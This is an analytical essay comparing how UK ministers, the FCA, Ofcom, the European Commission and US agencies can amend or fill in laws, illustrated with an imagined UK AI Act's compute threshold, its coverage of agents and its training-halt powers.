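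This argument doesn't apply to every rule that affects AI. A rule that keeps a good AI system out of radiology, for example, could kill people. The King's Speech briefing reports that nearly 750,000 scans and other imaging cases went unreported for more than four weeks over the past year, and that each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%. The stricter limits on loosening therefore make most sense for duties meant to prevent severe and irreversible harm.

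Parliament could avoid the problem by letting ministers only tighten those duties. But computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold would catch more and more harmless models, and ministers would need an Act to release them. It would be better to allow both and to make loosening harder:

> 41. Regulations under section 40 that release anyone from a duty in Part 2—
> (a) may not raise the figure in section 2 above 10²⁷,
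> (b) require published advice from the AI Security Institute on the risks, and
> (c) expire after 18 months.

Ministers would have to justify keeping the relaxation every 18 months, using evidence about newer models. Someone would also have to keep track of the expiry date. Berry recalls that several Tasmanian Acts expired by accident in the early 1980s because nobody had warned the minister in time. If the relaxation expired by accident, the stricter rule would at least return.

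Sandboxes could also help ministers tighten the law. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) suggested using them to test possible new laws where none exist yet. For example, a few developers could volunteer to follow a draft duty to report near misses, so that ministers would learn what it cost before applying it to everyone. This would need little or no new power, since a company can agree to do more than the law requires.

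### The imagined orders in both directions

The table shows whether each power would allow the threshold order, the scope order and the opposite of each. The sandbox column relies on the government's descriptions of the proposal.

| Change to the imagined AI Act | 2006 Act | Sandbox power |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Raise the threshold to 10²⁷ | Only if no necessary protection goes | For licensed developers, unless safety is a red line |
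| Add agents | No | No |
| Remove agents | Only if no necessary protection goes | For licensed developers, unless safety is a red line |

Lowering the threshold or adding agents would impose burdens, so neither change serves the 2006 Act's purpose of reducing them. A minister could include a small new burden in a package that reduced burdens overall, but bringing a whole group of developers under Part 2 would be hard to present that way.

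Raising the threshold would depend on the evidence. If the AI Security Institute found that no model trained with between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations had worrying capabilities, a minister could reasonably conclude that the tests were not a necessary protection for those models. That finding seems unlikely after the institute's cyber results in 2026. A sandbox could instead exempt a few developers of models in that range under close supervision, on condition that they keep the models' weights private.

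Exempting all AI agents from a law would usually fail under the 2006 Act, because an agent that spends people's money can plainly harm them. The minister would do better to exempt a narrow group, such as agents that can only book meeting rooms. A sandbox would suit agents quite well, because the licence could cap each agent's spending and the Lab could stop the trial if losses grew.

The 2006 Act applies to Acts passed before or after it. If Parliament passed the imagined AI Act with section 41 and nothing more, a minister could try to use the 2006 Act to raise the threshold beyond 10²⁷, or to repeal section 41 as a burden on developers. The conditions in section 3 of the 2006 Act might well prevent this, but the AI Act could rule it out with one sentence stating that orders under the 2006 Act may not amend it. The AI Act would need the same protection from the Regulating for Growth Bill.

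## Giving the power to a regulator: financial rules and Ofcom's codes

Ministers hold all the amending powers described so far. A regulator that tests AI systems every week would probably notice an outdated rule before a minister did, so Parliament might save time by letting the regulator amend the Act. Parliament doesn't seem to have given any independent regulator a general power to do this. The financial regulators and Ofcom write many detailed rules and codes, but they can't change the Acts they work under.

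Parliament has instead kept much of the detail out of those Acts, so the regulators can update it without a Henry VIII clause.

### Financial rules

Firms need authorisation for many kinds of financial business in the UK, and two regulators write most of the detailed requirements for them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Both regulators' present rule-making powers come from the *Financial Services Act 2012*, which replaced the relevant part of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*.

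Section 137A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) make any rules for authorised firms that "appear to the FCA to be necessary or expedient" for advancing its operational objectives. Those objectives are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition. Neither House of Parliament votes on the rules. The FCA can fine a firm that breaks one, although the breach is not in itself a crime.

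The objectives limit the purposes for which the FCA can make rules, but only loosely, because the FCA judges for itself what would advance them. The limit on who must obey is firmer. The FCA's general rules bind only authorised firms, and the Treasury decides by order which activities need authorisation. In 2026 the Treasury added activities involving cryptoassets. The FCA could not have added them itself, however risky it thought they were.

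Within those limits the FCA can move fairly quickly. A 2026 consultation paper from the FCA gave people five weeks to comment on each of several changes. One would let certain funds hold a type of cryptoasset investment worth up to 10% of their property. That figure resembles a compute threshold, since it is a number that decides how much risk is acceptable, and the FCA can change it later without asking a minister. (Five weeks is only the time for comments. The FCA also has to write the proposal and consider the replies.)

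The FCA can also waive or modify many of its rules for a single firm, so it can run a sandbox without a Henry VIII clause if the obstacle is one of its own rules and not an Act.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 extended this system to law inherited from the EU. Ministers had written some of that law under section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972, and it restricted the regulators even where they already had power to make rules, according to the *Legal background* section of the 2023 Act's explanatory notes. The 2023 Act revokes most of the inherited law so that the regulators can replace it with their own rules. Parliament arranged for the old text to be removed rather than giving the regulators power to amend it, which is almost the opposite of a Henry VIII clause. An AI Act could avoid the problem from the start by leaving test methods out of the statute for a regulator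 to set.

### What binds the financial regulators

Under section 138I of the 2000 Act, the FCA must consult the PRA before making a rule, and then publish a draft with an explanation of its purpose and a cost-benefit analysis. It must consider the comments it receives and publish an account of them and of its response. If the final rule differs significantly from the draft, it must explain the difference and publish a new cost-benefit analysis.

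Where the FCA can't reasonably estimate a cost or benefit, it has to say so and explain why. An AI regulator would probably have to do this often, because nobody has good data on how much a safety test reduces the chance of an attack that has never happened. The 2023 Act set up an independent panel of experts to advise the FCA on its cost-benefit analyses. Section 138L lets the FCA skip consultation if the delay would harm consumers.

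These duties are stricter than those on most ministers, who have no general duty to consult before making an order. But Parliament has much less control over the result. If a committee of either House comments on a draft rule, the FCA must describe how it considered the comments, but can still make the rule. Both regulators must also report on how they have advanced a newer objective, the UK's competitiveness and growth, and the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* requires the Treasury to lay those reports before Parliament. MPs who still object to a rule would have to persuade the regulator or change the law.

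### How Ofcom makes a code

Ofcom's codes recommend ways to meet the broad duties in the Online Safety Act. The procedure for making them is in Part 3 of the Act:

1. Ofcom prepares a draft. It must consult the Secretary of State, people who represent companies, users, children and victims, several public commissioners, and experts in fields such as human rights and emerging technology.
2. Ofcom submits the draft to the Secretary of State, who must lay it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable.
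3. Either House can reject the draft within 40 days, not counting long recesses. Ofcom then has to write another.
4. If neither House objects, Ofcom must issue the code, which takes effect 21 days later.

The Secretary of State can direct Ofcom to modify a draft code, but only to comply with an international obligation or for reasons such as national security or public health. A direction can't require Ofcom to recommend a particular measure, and in most cases both Houses must approve the modified draft. If the minister agrees that an amendment is minor, Ofcom can make it without consulting or putting it before Parliament.

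A code is formally weaker than an FCA rule. A company can choose other measures if they meet the duty, and ignoring a code is not automatically a breach, though a court must take any relevant part of it into account. But the Act treats a company that follows the recommended measures as having complied with the duty, which gives companies a strong reason to do what the code recommends and little more. In Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), a record of a Commons debate, the MP Jeremy Wright said, "If it is not in the code, services probably will not do it." Eight months later a peer complained that the codes had become "a ceiling, not a floor", according to Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Regret* (2025).

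The Act also made the start of some duties depend on when Ofcom drafted its codes. The duties on illegal content and children's safety, for example, applied only from the day the first code about them came into force. Parliament gave Ofcom 18 months to submit those first codes, with a possible extension of up to a year.

### The code changes of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the online safety minister laid before Parliament a new code and amendments to four existing ones. According to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), they recommend that certain services use technology to detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse material, and compare uploads against databases of known abuse and terrorist material. Services should also ban users who share child sexual abuse material and keep illegal content out of children's recommended feeds.

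Strictly, these changes are recommendations about how to meet existing duties, although DCMS's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) called them "new laws". The practical difference may be small, given the protection for companies that follow a code.

The changes began with a consultation that Ofcom opened on 30 June 2025. Ofcom later took two subjects out of the package and dealt with them faster.

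| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Ofcom opens the consultation |
| October 2025 | Consultation closes |
| 18 May 2026 | Ofcom decides on measures against sharing intimate images without consent |
| 1 June 2026 | Minister lays the intimate image measures |
| 9 June 2026 | Ofcom decides on measures for public safety crises |
| 2 November 2026 | Crisis measures take effect |
| 16 November 2026 | Minister lays the rest of the package |
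| Late January or February 2027 | Rest of the package probably takes effect |

The last row is an estimate that allows for the Christmas recess and assumes neither House objects. The main package took 16 and a half months from first consultation to reaching Parliament. If the AI Security Institute's estimate from February 2026 was roughly right, the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete would have grown about elevenfold in that time. The package will probably take about 19 months in total, as long as the Online Safety Bill spent in Parliament, though the government had consulted on the bill beforehand.

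Parliament accounts for only a small part of the delay. More than a year passed between the end of the consultation and Ofcom's final decision. Parliament's stage can also be slow. The dates in Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* show that the crisis measures took effect almost five months after Ofcom decided on them. That period included the summer recess.

The fast-tracked measures suggest that Ofcom can move faster when politicians want it to. According to DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, the Prime Minister promised rapid action on intimate images in February 2026, and Ofcom expedited its measures on the subject in light of such interest. The minister laid them five and a half months before the main package. The crisis measures had a similar history, after the disorder that followed the Southport murders in 2024.

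### Ofcom's account of why it is slow

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, responded to criticism that the regulator was slow when he appeared before MPs in October 2026. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), he said Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes, and that this work doesn't look like activity from outside. He said Ofcom cannot measure companies against a code or begin enforcement until the code exists. He also said that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that Ofcom had two lawyers in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

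Large AI developers could afford to do the same, so any AI regulator would probably also work slowly and keep careful records. Cheshire's point about enforcement applies better to the first codes than to later ones, because once the first code on a duty is in force, Ofcom can enforce the duty while it improves the code.

Consultation duties can't be the whole explanation either, because the FCA has them too. But the FCA's five-week consultations mostly concern modest changes, while Ofcom was deciding whether to recommend that companies scan what people upload. Ofcom would be wrong to rush such a decision, because a mistake could expose private messages or remove lawful speech. About 50 respondents commented on the intimate image measures, and some warned that databases might contain images nobody had checked.

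Graham Smith, a lawyer who writes about internet regulation, thinks a system that required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years. Smith fears a cycle in which Parliament delegates to gain flexibility, dislikes the results, writes more detail into the Act, and then finds the Act too rigid.

### Orders that follow a regulator's decision

Parliament could also let a regulator decide what needs changing and have a minister amend the Act. Section 141A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 is a limited version of this. If a regulator changes rules that an Act refers to, the Treasury or the Secretary of State can amend the reference by order.

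Ministers used this power in December 2021. According to the official publisher TSO's entry for the instrument, *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Consequential Amendments of References to Rules)* (2021), they made it on 8 December, laid it two days later and brought it into force on 1 January. The four-page instrument amended the 2000 Act itself.

The 2023 Act added a wider power, now section 141B. Once the regulator has made rules, the Treasury can make regulations "amending an enactment that is consequential on rules" so that the legislation fits them, whether or not the enactment mentions the rules.

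A power like section 141B would be of limited help with AI, because it only allows amendments that follow from rules the regulator already has the power to make. Suppose the AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the regulator wanted 10²⁵. The regulator's rules couldn't contradict the Act, so there would be no valid rule for an amendment to follow from.

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 comes closer to what an AI Act would need. It lists controlled drugs in a schedule, which the government can amend by Order in Council if both Houses approve. Before laying a draft order, the minister must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs or have received its recommendation. The Council is an expert adviser, not a regulator. The government can reject its advice, as it did when it moved cannabis to a stricter class in 2009, but Parliament still knows what the advice was.

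A drafter could strengthen this by making the minister respond:

> 42. (1) The regulator may recommend an amendment of section 2 or Schedule 1, and must publish its reasons.
> (2) Within 60 days the minister must—
> (a) lay draft regulations that make the amendment, or
> (b) publish reasons for not doing so.

Both Houses would still vote on any change to the compute threshold or the list of systems. Most Henry VIII clauses let a minister hold a power to update the law without ever using it, and the deadline would address that problem.

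### The accountability objection

A regulator can have expertise that MPs lack, and it doesn't have to win elections. The objection is that voters can't remove it. If a minister sets a compute threshold that turns out to be reckless, MPs can demand an explanation in the Commons and the public can vote the government out. By contrast, the head of a regulator answers questions from a select committee a few times a year.

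One reply is that Parliament sets the regulator's aims, so the regulator only decides how to achieve them. This works well for test methods but less well where aims conflict, as when Ofcom weighs child protection against privacy, or an AI regulator weighs the drawbacks of delaying a model against a small chance of disaster. Expertise alone doesn't settle those choices. Under the Online Safety Act, the Secretary of State, not Ofcom, can revise by regulations the objectives that Ofcom's codes must serve.

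Courts can review regulators' decisions, and regulators have to explain themselves in more detail than ministers do. The second point is probably the best argument for the FCA model. But explanations help only if someone can act on them, and Parliament's control over codes looks weak in practice. In May 2025 a peer tabled a motion to regret the first children's codes. The Lords debated it on 30 October, according to Westminster Brief's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2025), three months after the children's duties had taken effect.

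A regulator's independence is useful when ministers have reasons to be lenient with companies. A government that wants investment from AI developers may be slow to tighten their duties, while a regulator with a safety objective would at least have to justify doing nothing.

Critics of Ofcom, however, mostly complain that it does too little. In evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026), several people who had worked on the Online Safety Act said that Ofcom was reading it too cautiously. Damian Collins, a former minister for the bill, disputed Ofcom's view that the Act doesn't oblige platforms to proactively look for illegal content. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the idea behind the Act, noted that the codes concentrate on what the Act specifically mentions, such as age checks. Wright still defended broad duties, because a list of dos and don'ts goes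 out of date "almost as soon as you have finished writing it".

Woods's observation suggests that if Parliament passes a short AI Act and lets a regulator fill in the rest, the regulator may do little that the Act doesn't spell out, particularly if developers are likely to sue. Ministers couldn't easily correct this under the Ofcom model, because they can't order Ofcom to recommend a particular measure. Parliament would probably need to name the main risks in the Act and leave only the methods to the regulator.

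### What a regulator could do with the imagined orders

The threshold order lowers the figure in section 2 from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. That figure decides who has duties at all, so its nearest equivalent in finance is the Treasury's list of regulated activities. A strict copy of the financial model would therefore leave it to a minister. The regulator could set other figures in its rules, for instance by requiring a longer set of tests for models above 5 × 10²⁶. Parliament could depart from the model and give the regulator the main figure too, within limits:

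> 2. "Covered model" means a model trained using more computing operations than the number in the regulator's rules, which must be between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷.

This would be faster than an order, and a court could easily tell if the regulator had exceeded its powers. But the regulator could bring many more companies under the Act without a vote.

Ofcom's model would not allow the threshold order, because a code can't extend a duty to a company that doesn't already have it. A code can still treat the companies covered by the Act differently from one another. According to DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes*, the crisis measures apply to large services at medium risk and to services of any size at high risk. An AI code could recommend harder tests for more capable models, which would be better than relying on training compute alone.

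Neither model would let the regulator make the whole scope order, which adds agents that operate software, accounts or payments. Under the financial model, the regulator could make part of it, because section 137A covers authorised firms' unregulated activities as well as their regulated ones. It could make rules about agents built by a developer already under the Act, but not about those of a start-up that built only agents. Under the Ofcom model, a code could recommend ways to test agents only if the Act's duties already covered them. Under section 42, the regulator could recommend the whole order, and the minister would have to answer within 60 days.

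A regulator could not make most of the changes in the new-power order, which lets a regulator halt training and adds a five-year prison sentence. Neither the FCA's general rules nor Ofcom's codes can create crimes, and section 42 covers only the threshold and the list of systems. But a regulator with a power as broad as section 137A might achieve much of the halt by making a rule that developers must stop training any model that fails a certain safety test, and saying this was necessary for its safety objective. Developers could challenge the rule as something Parliament never contemplated, but they could not rely on the courts' habit of reading Henry VIII powers narrowly, because the regulator would not be amending an Act.

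Ofcom has to ask for powers that its Act does not give it. In October Oliver Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, sent a Lords committee its ideas for stronger powers in the letter *Online Safety Act*. They included blocking a site that refuses to pay a fine, and applying for court orders before a site that has withdrawn from the UK comes back. He also suggested letting Ofcom make a company take interim action in urgent cases without first going to court, which is fairly close to a power to halt AI training.

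## The EU AI Act: what the European Commission may amend by itself

The European Commission can amend parts of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, by itself through "delegated acts", the nearest EU equivalent of orders made under a Henry VIII clause. Like a minister, the Commission proposes laws, and like a regulator, it enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The EU's treaties limit what legislators can delegate, but British law places no such limit on Parliament.

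### Article 290 and "essential elements"

An EU law normally needs the agreement of both the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states. Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) allows such a law to give the Commission the power to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of it. The law must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power, and it must settle the essential elements itself.

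Section 40 of the imagined AI Act, which lets ministers do anything an Act could do, would almost certainly fail this test. Section 216A of the Online Safety Act probably would too, because it covers "any provision" of that Act and has no set duration. The Treaty ranks above ordinary EU laws, so the EU's Court of Justice can strike down both the power and anything made under it, whereas a British court can quash only the order.

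The Treaty doesn't define "essential". The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Parliament v Council* (2012). An EU law on border controls allowed the Council to add rules on surveillance. In 2010 the Council used this power to let border guards stop, board, search and seize ships at sea, and to set priorities for where they should land the people they intercepted or rescued. The Parliament sued, and the Court annulled the rules.

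The Court held that legislators must make the political choices themselves, particularly where they have to weigh conflicting interests. It thought that giving guards enforcement powers "entails political choices", in a passage quoted by the blog Migrants at Sea, and that these powers could interfere seriously with people's fundamental rights. It also said that judges must decide what is essential from objective factors, so legislators can't make a matter non-essential by calling it that. (The case concerned an older kind of delegated power, but the Court has since applied the same reasoning to Article 290.)

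This test is vague, because almost any change to a law involves some political choice. In practice its results are much like those of the British cases on legal aid and protest, in which judges also left fundamental changes to the legislature. But the British judges were working out what Parliament had meant to allow, so Parliament could have allowed more by saying so clearly, whereas EU legislators can't delegate power over an essential element however clearly they word it.

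A power to supplement a law also does not allow the Commission to amend its text. Van der Mei, in *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission Post-Lisbon*, discusses a 2016 case about an EU infrastructure fund. The Commission had used a power to supplement the law to insert a new part into an annex. The Court annulled the change because supplementing means adding detail in a separate act and leaving the legislators' text as it is.

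### What the Commission may change

The table lists the Commission's main powers to amend the AI Act. It follows the current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Part of the Act | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|
| Annex III: high-risk uses of AI | Add, modify or remove a use |
| Article 6(3): exemptions for low-risk systems within those uses | Add, modify or delete an exemption |
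| Article 43: checks before sale | Require an outside assessor for more kinds of high-risk system |
| Article 51: general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Change the compute threshold and add benchmarks |
| Annex XIII: criteria for designating such models individually | Specify and update the criteria |
| Annexes IV to VII, XI and XII | Update technical documents and assessment procedures |
| Annex XIV: codes for what outside assessors may check | Add, withdraw or move a code |

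Several of these powers allow the Commission to amend the Act's articles as well as its annexes, but none covers the definitions, the banned practices in Article 5 or the fines.

Annex III matters most to ordinary companies. It groups high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, into eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, document it and allow for human oversight. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of these areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. Article 7 gives eleven criteria for judging the risk, including how many people depend on the system's output and whether they can reverse the harm.

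To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses any significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. This resembles the "necessary protection" condition in the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006. The rules on exemptions are even more cautious. The Commission *may* add an exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems are harmless, but it *must* delete one if similar evidence shows that people need the protection.

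Only the EU's legislators can add a ninth area to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Article 112 requires the Commission to report on whether the areas need changing by August 2028 and every four years after that, which is slow for a list meant to keep up with AI.

### A threshold that is only a presumption

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Because a compute threshold determines which companies have these duties, setting it looks rather like a political choice. The Act partly avoids this problem through the way it uses the threshold.

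Under Article 51 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them, but its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that was trained with less computation but is just as capable. Because legislators chose the test and the number is only evidence of whether a model meets it, the number is much easier to defend as a non-essential element.

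The imagined AI Act has no such test behind its number, since "covered model" simply means one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A drafter could copy the EU's approach:

> 2. (1) "Covered model" means a model that could give substantial help to a person attacking essential services or making a weapon capable of mass casualties.
> (2) A model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations is presumed to be a covered model unless its developer shows otherwise.

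A minister who changed the figure would then have to explain how the new one identified dangerous models better, and a court could check the explanation against subsection (1).

This version deliberately drops the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. An older model may stop meeting the EU test as the best models improve, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Society may have better defences by then, but the EU test doesn't take those defences into account.

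### How Parliament and the Council can stop a delegated act

Article 97 sets out the controls, and the current version is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The powers last for five years, in most cases from 1 August 2024. This is a weak sunset, because they renew automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on the powers nine months before the period ends, so legislators get a reminder before the deadline to object.

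The Parliament or the Council can also revoke a delegated power at any time. Delegated acts already in force stay in force, so if the Commission had raised the threshold to 10²⁷ and the Parliament then revoked the power, the higher threshold would remain until new legislation changed it.

The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object to the act, though they can't amend it, and either can extend this period to six months. The act takes effect early only if both say they won't object.

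This is a negative procedure with a compulsory waiting period. A British instrument under the negative procedure can take effect before anyone has debated it, so the EU version is safer. But an objection in the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so every abstention or absence helps the Commission. Under a similar requirement in 2010, the border rules survived even though more members voted to block them than to let them through. In the Council, an objection needs a qualified majority, so a few governments can't stop an act.

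The wait also makes delegated acts fairly slow. Including a few weeks for public comment, a finished draft would usually take at least four months to become law, and up to seven if either body asked for more time. A British affirmative instrument normally takes four to six weeks.

The Commission also makes "implementing acts", which settle how to apply a law but can't amend it. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft on how the Commission will evaluate general-purpose models and choose independent experts to help.

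### How the definition of AI moved out of reach

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission sought more power than it eventually received. The proposal defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the techniques in Annex I, which listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group that included statistical methods, search and optimisation. Article 4 would have let the Commission update the list by delegated act as technology and the market changed, as long as the new techniques were similar to those already listed.

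Many companies and member states thought the list was too broad. It included statistical methods, so it could have covered a spreadsheet that fits a line to last year's sales, which few people would call AI. In December 2022 the Council narrowed the definition and deleted the annex, along with the Commission's power to amend it. The Parliament also put its definition in the main text, and based it on that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

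The final Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Its definition of an AI system names no techniques, and the Commission cannot amend it using the powers in Article 97.

There were good reasons for the change. The definition determines what the whole Act applies to, so it is clearly an essential element, and a delegated act that widened it would have invited a challenge under Article 290. The proposal's requirement that new techniques be similar to the old ones would have helped the Commission defend such an act, but not by much if the act brought in thousands of companies. Businesses also wanted to know whether the Act covered them without monitoring an annex for amendments. A definition based on what a system does needs fewer updates than a list of techniques, so the power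 to amend it became less necessary.

The proposed power to update the annex's list of AI techniques would not have solved the biggest problem that arose while legislators were debating the proposal. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, uses machine learning, which was already the first item on the list. The proposal lacked duties for developers of general-purpose models, so the Parliament and the Council had to add a chapter on them. The drafters had expected new techniques, but the important change was that one model could do thousands of tasks. Any narrow updating power has this problem, because its drafters have to guess which part of the law will go out of date.

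The Commission kept some influence over the definition of an AI system through guidelines. In February 2025 it said that basic data processing and simple prediction systems fall outside the Act. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a small company without lawyers will probably follow them.

### What changed in 2026

The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The Parliament approved an amended version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amended regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

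The new law left the Commission's existing powers over high-risk uses and the compute threshold unchanged and added three more. The most significant is in Article 2(13), under which the Commission must specify by August 2027 where companies can skip some of the Act's duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, because other EU law already protects people at least as well. The Commission may only "supplement" the Act, so it can't edit the duties themselves, but for the products concerned the result will be much the same as an exemption. This power is safer than those planned for the UK's sandboxes, at least as the government has described them, because it can't be used to lower overall protection.

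The second power covers Annex XIV, a new list of codes used to show which kinds of AI each outside assessor is competent to check. The third is in a separate law on machinery. The omnibus took most machinery out of the AI Act's direct control and required the Commission to write matching safety requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The Commission will therefore use delegated acts to write rules that legislators had originally put in the AI Act, although it must follow the Act's requirements closely.

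Legislators also used the omnibus to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for this and systems without reasonable safeguards against it. It applies from 2 December 2026. The British government took a Henry VIII power in response to much the same scandal, but won't open its consultation on how to use that power until 8 December.

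The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Members added it, along with several limits, for instance on cartoonish images and medical uses. The Commission could not have added the ban by delegated act, and members could not have added it if the Act had been changed that way. The comparison makes the EU look somewhat better than it should, because the omnibus was already in progress when members needed it, but the British government had a bill in progress too.

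### Why the start dates needed a new law

The main reason for the omnibus was that the duties on high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, since updated) explains that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then another in August. They published the first standard in October 2026, when most of the others were still unfinished.

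The Commission could not postpone the duties on high-risk AI by itself, because their start dates are in Article 113, which Article 97 gives it no power to amend. The EU had to pass a law to change the dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it decided that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than those same two dates. Legislators kept the dates but removed the Commission's decision. This gave companies certainty about when the duties start, but the duties can't start early even if the standards are ready sooner.

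A British minister could probably have postponed the deadline without new legislation, since Acts routinely let ministers choose when particular sections start. The EU had to pass the omnibus, which took just over eight months and came into force six days before the old deadline, so for most of that time companies didn't know whether to spend money on complying by August. But a power to choose the start date also allows indefinite delay, and a Commission under pressure from industry might have kept finding that the standards weren't ready.

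Eight months is also not much longer than the seven a contested delegated act could take. Even with 27 governments and a Parliament of 720 members, the EU can evidently amend its AI law fairly quickly when a deadline forces it to.

### A power nobody has used

No delegated act appears to have amended the AI Act so far. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the July law the first formal set of amendments, and the Commission's online copy of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ in late November.

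The threshold for "systemic" AI models was an obvious candidate for amendment. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that people saw the figure as outdated and that the Commission was planning to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of the technology's dangers, also supported revising it. The Commission could have changed the figure without a new law, and Article 51 says that it "shall" do so when necessary, but the figure was still the same sixteen months after the report.

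There may be good reasons for the delay. The Commission can already designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue for an exemption, so a slightly wrong number does less harm than it would in the imagined AI Act. But somebody still had to choose the number, so the delay can't be blamed on the lack of a power.

### The imagined orders under the EU Act

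The threshold order is one of the changes that the EU Act expressly allows. Since the EU figure is already 10²⁵, the realistic choices are to raise it or to go lower still:

> In Article 51(2), "10²⁵" is replaced by "10²⁶".

Raising the computation threshold would probably be lawful, because the Commission may change it to reflect the state of the art, and the best models now use far more computation than they did when legislators chose the figure. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would be harder, because the Commission would have to show that models trained with so little computation can match the most advanced ones. Better algorithms might make that true one day.

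The Act thus makes the threshold easier to loosen than to tighten, the opposite of its approach to high-risk uses. Legislators could have avoided this by adding the condition they used for Annex III, that a change must not lower the overall level of protection.

The scope order brings in agents that operate software, accounts or payments, and the Commission could not make most of it by itself. Agents already fit the definition of an AI system, but Annex III classifies systems as high-risk by what people use them for, while the order covers agents because of how they work. The Commission could perhaps add agents that manage people's claims for welfare benefits, since access to essential services is one of the annex's eight areas. An agent that does someone's shopping fits none of those areas, so making it high-risk would require a new law.

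The Commission can amend Annex XIV, which mentions "Agentic AI". But the annex's codes only show which assessors can check which systems, so a new code for shopping agents would not impose any duties on the developers of those agents.

The Commission might not yet be able to make even the order on benefits. *Article 7*, a page in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the Act, gives December 2027 as the earliest start date for the power to amend Annex III, because the power is in the same part of the Act as the postponed duties. Under Article 97, however, the Commission has held the power since August 2024. Lawyers could argue for either date, but it would be odd if delaying the duties had also delayed the power to update the list.

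The new-power order, which lets a regulator halt training and creates a five-year prison sentence, could not be made as a delegated act because neither part is on the list in Article 97. A power to stop a company's work is also fairly similar to the border guards' power to stop a ship, so the Court would probably treat it as essential. The Act doesn't generally apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and a delegated act can't remove that exclusion. Member states decide whether breaking most of the Act's rules is a crime.

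Legislators had instead put strong powers for the Commission in the Act from the beginning. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It could use these powers to keep a dangerous model off the European market, but not to stop a developer from training it.

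## The United States: why agencies write rules but cannot amend statutes

Congress could not give a federal agency a power like the one in section 216A of the Online Safety Act, which lets a British minister rewrite most of that Act. In the United States, only a new statute can change the text of an old one. But Congress can leave a lot out of a statute and tell an agency to supply it in rules, and the courts have nearly always accepted this. So an agency that can't change a compute threshold in a statute could still set one in its own rules, if Congress left the number to the agency.

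### Cancelling part of a statute

The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 let the President "cancel" certain items of spending or tax relief in a bill within five days of signing it into law. In August 1997 President Clinton cancelled a provision that spared New York from repaying as much as $2.6 billion in federal health funding. He also cancelled a tax break for people who sold food-processing companies to farmers' cooperatives. New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers were among those who sued.

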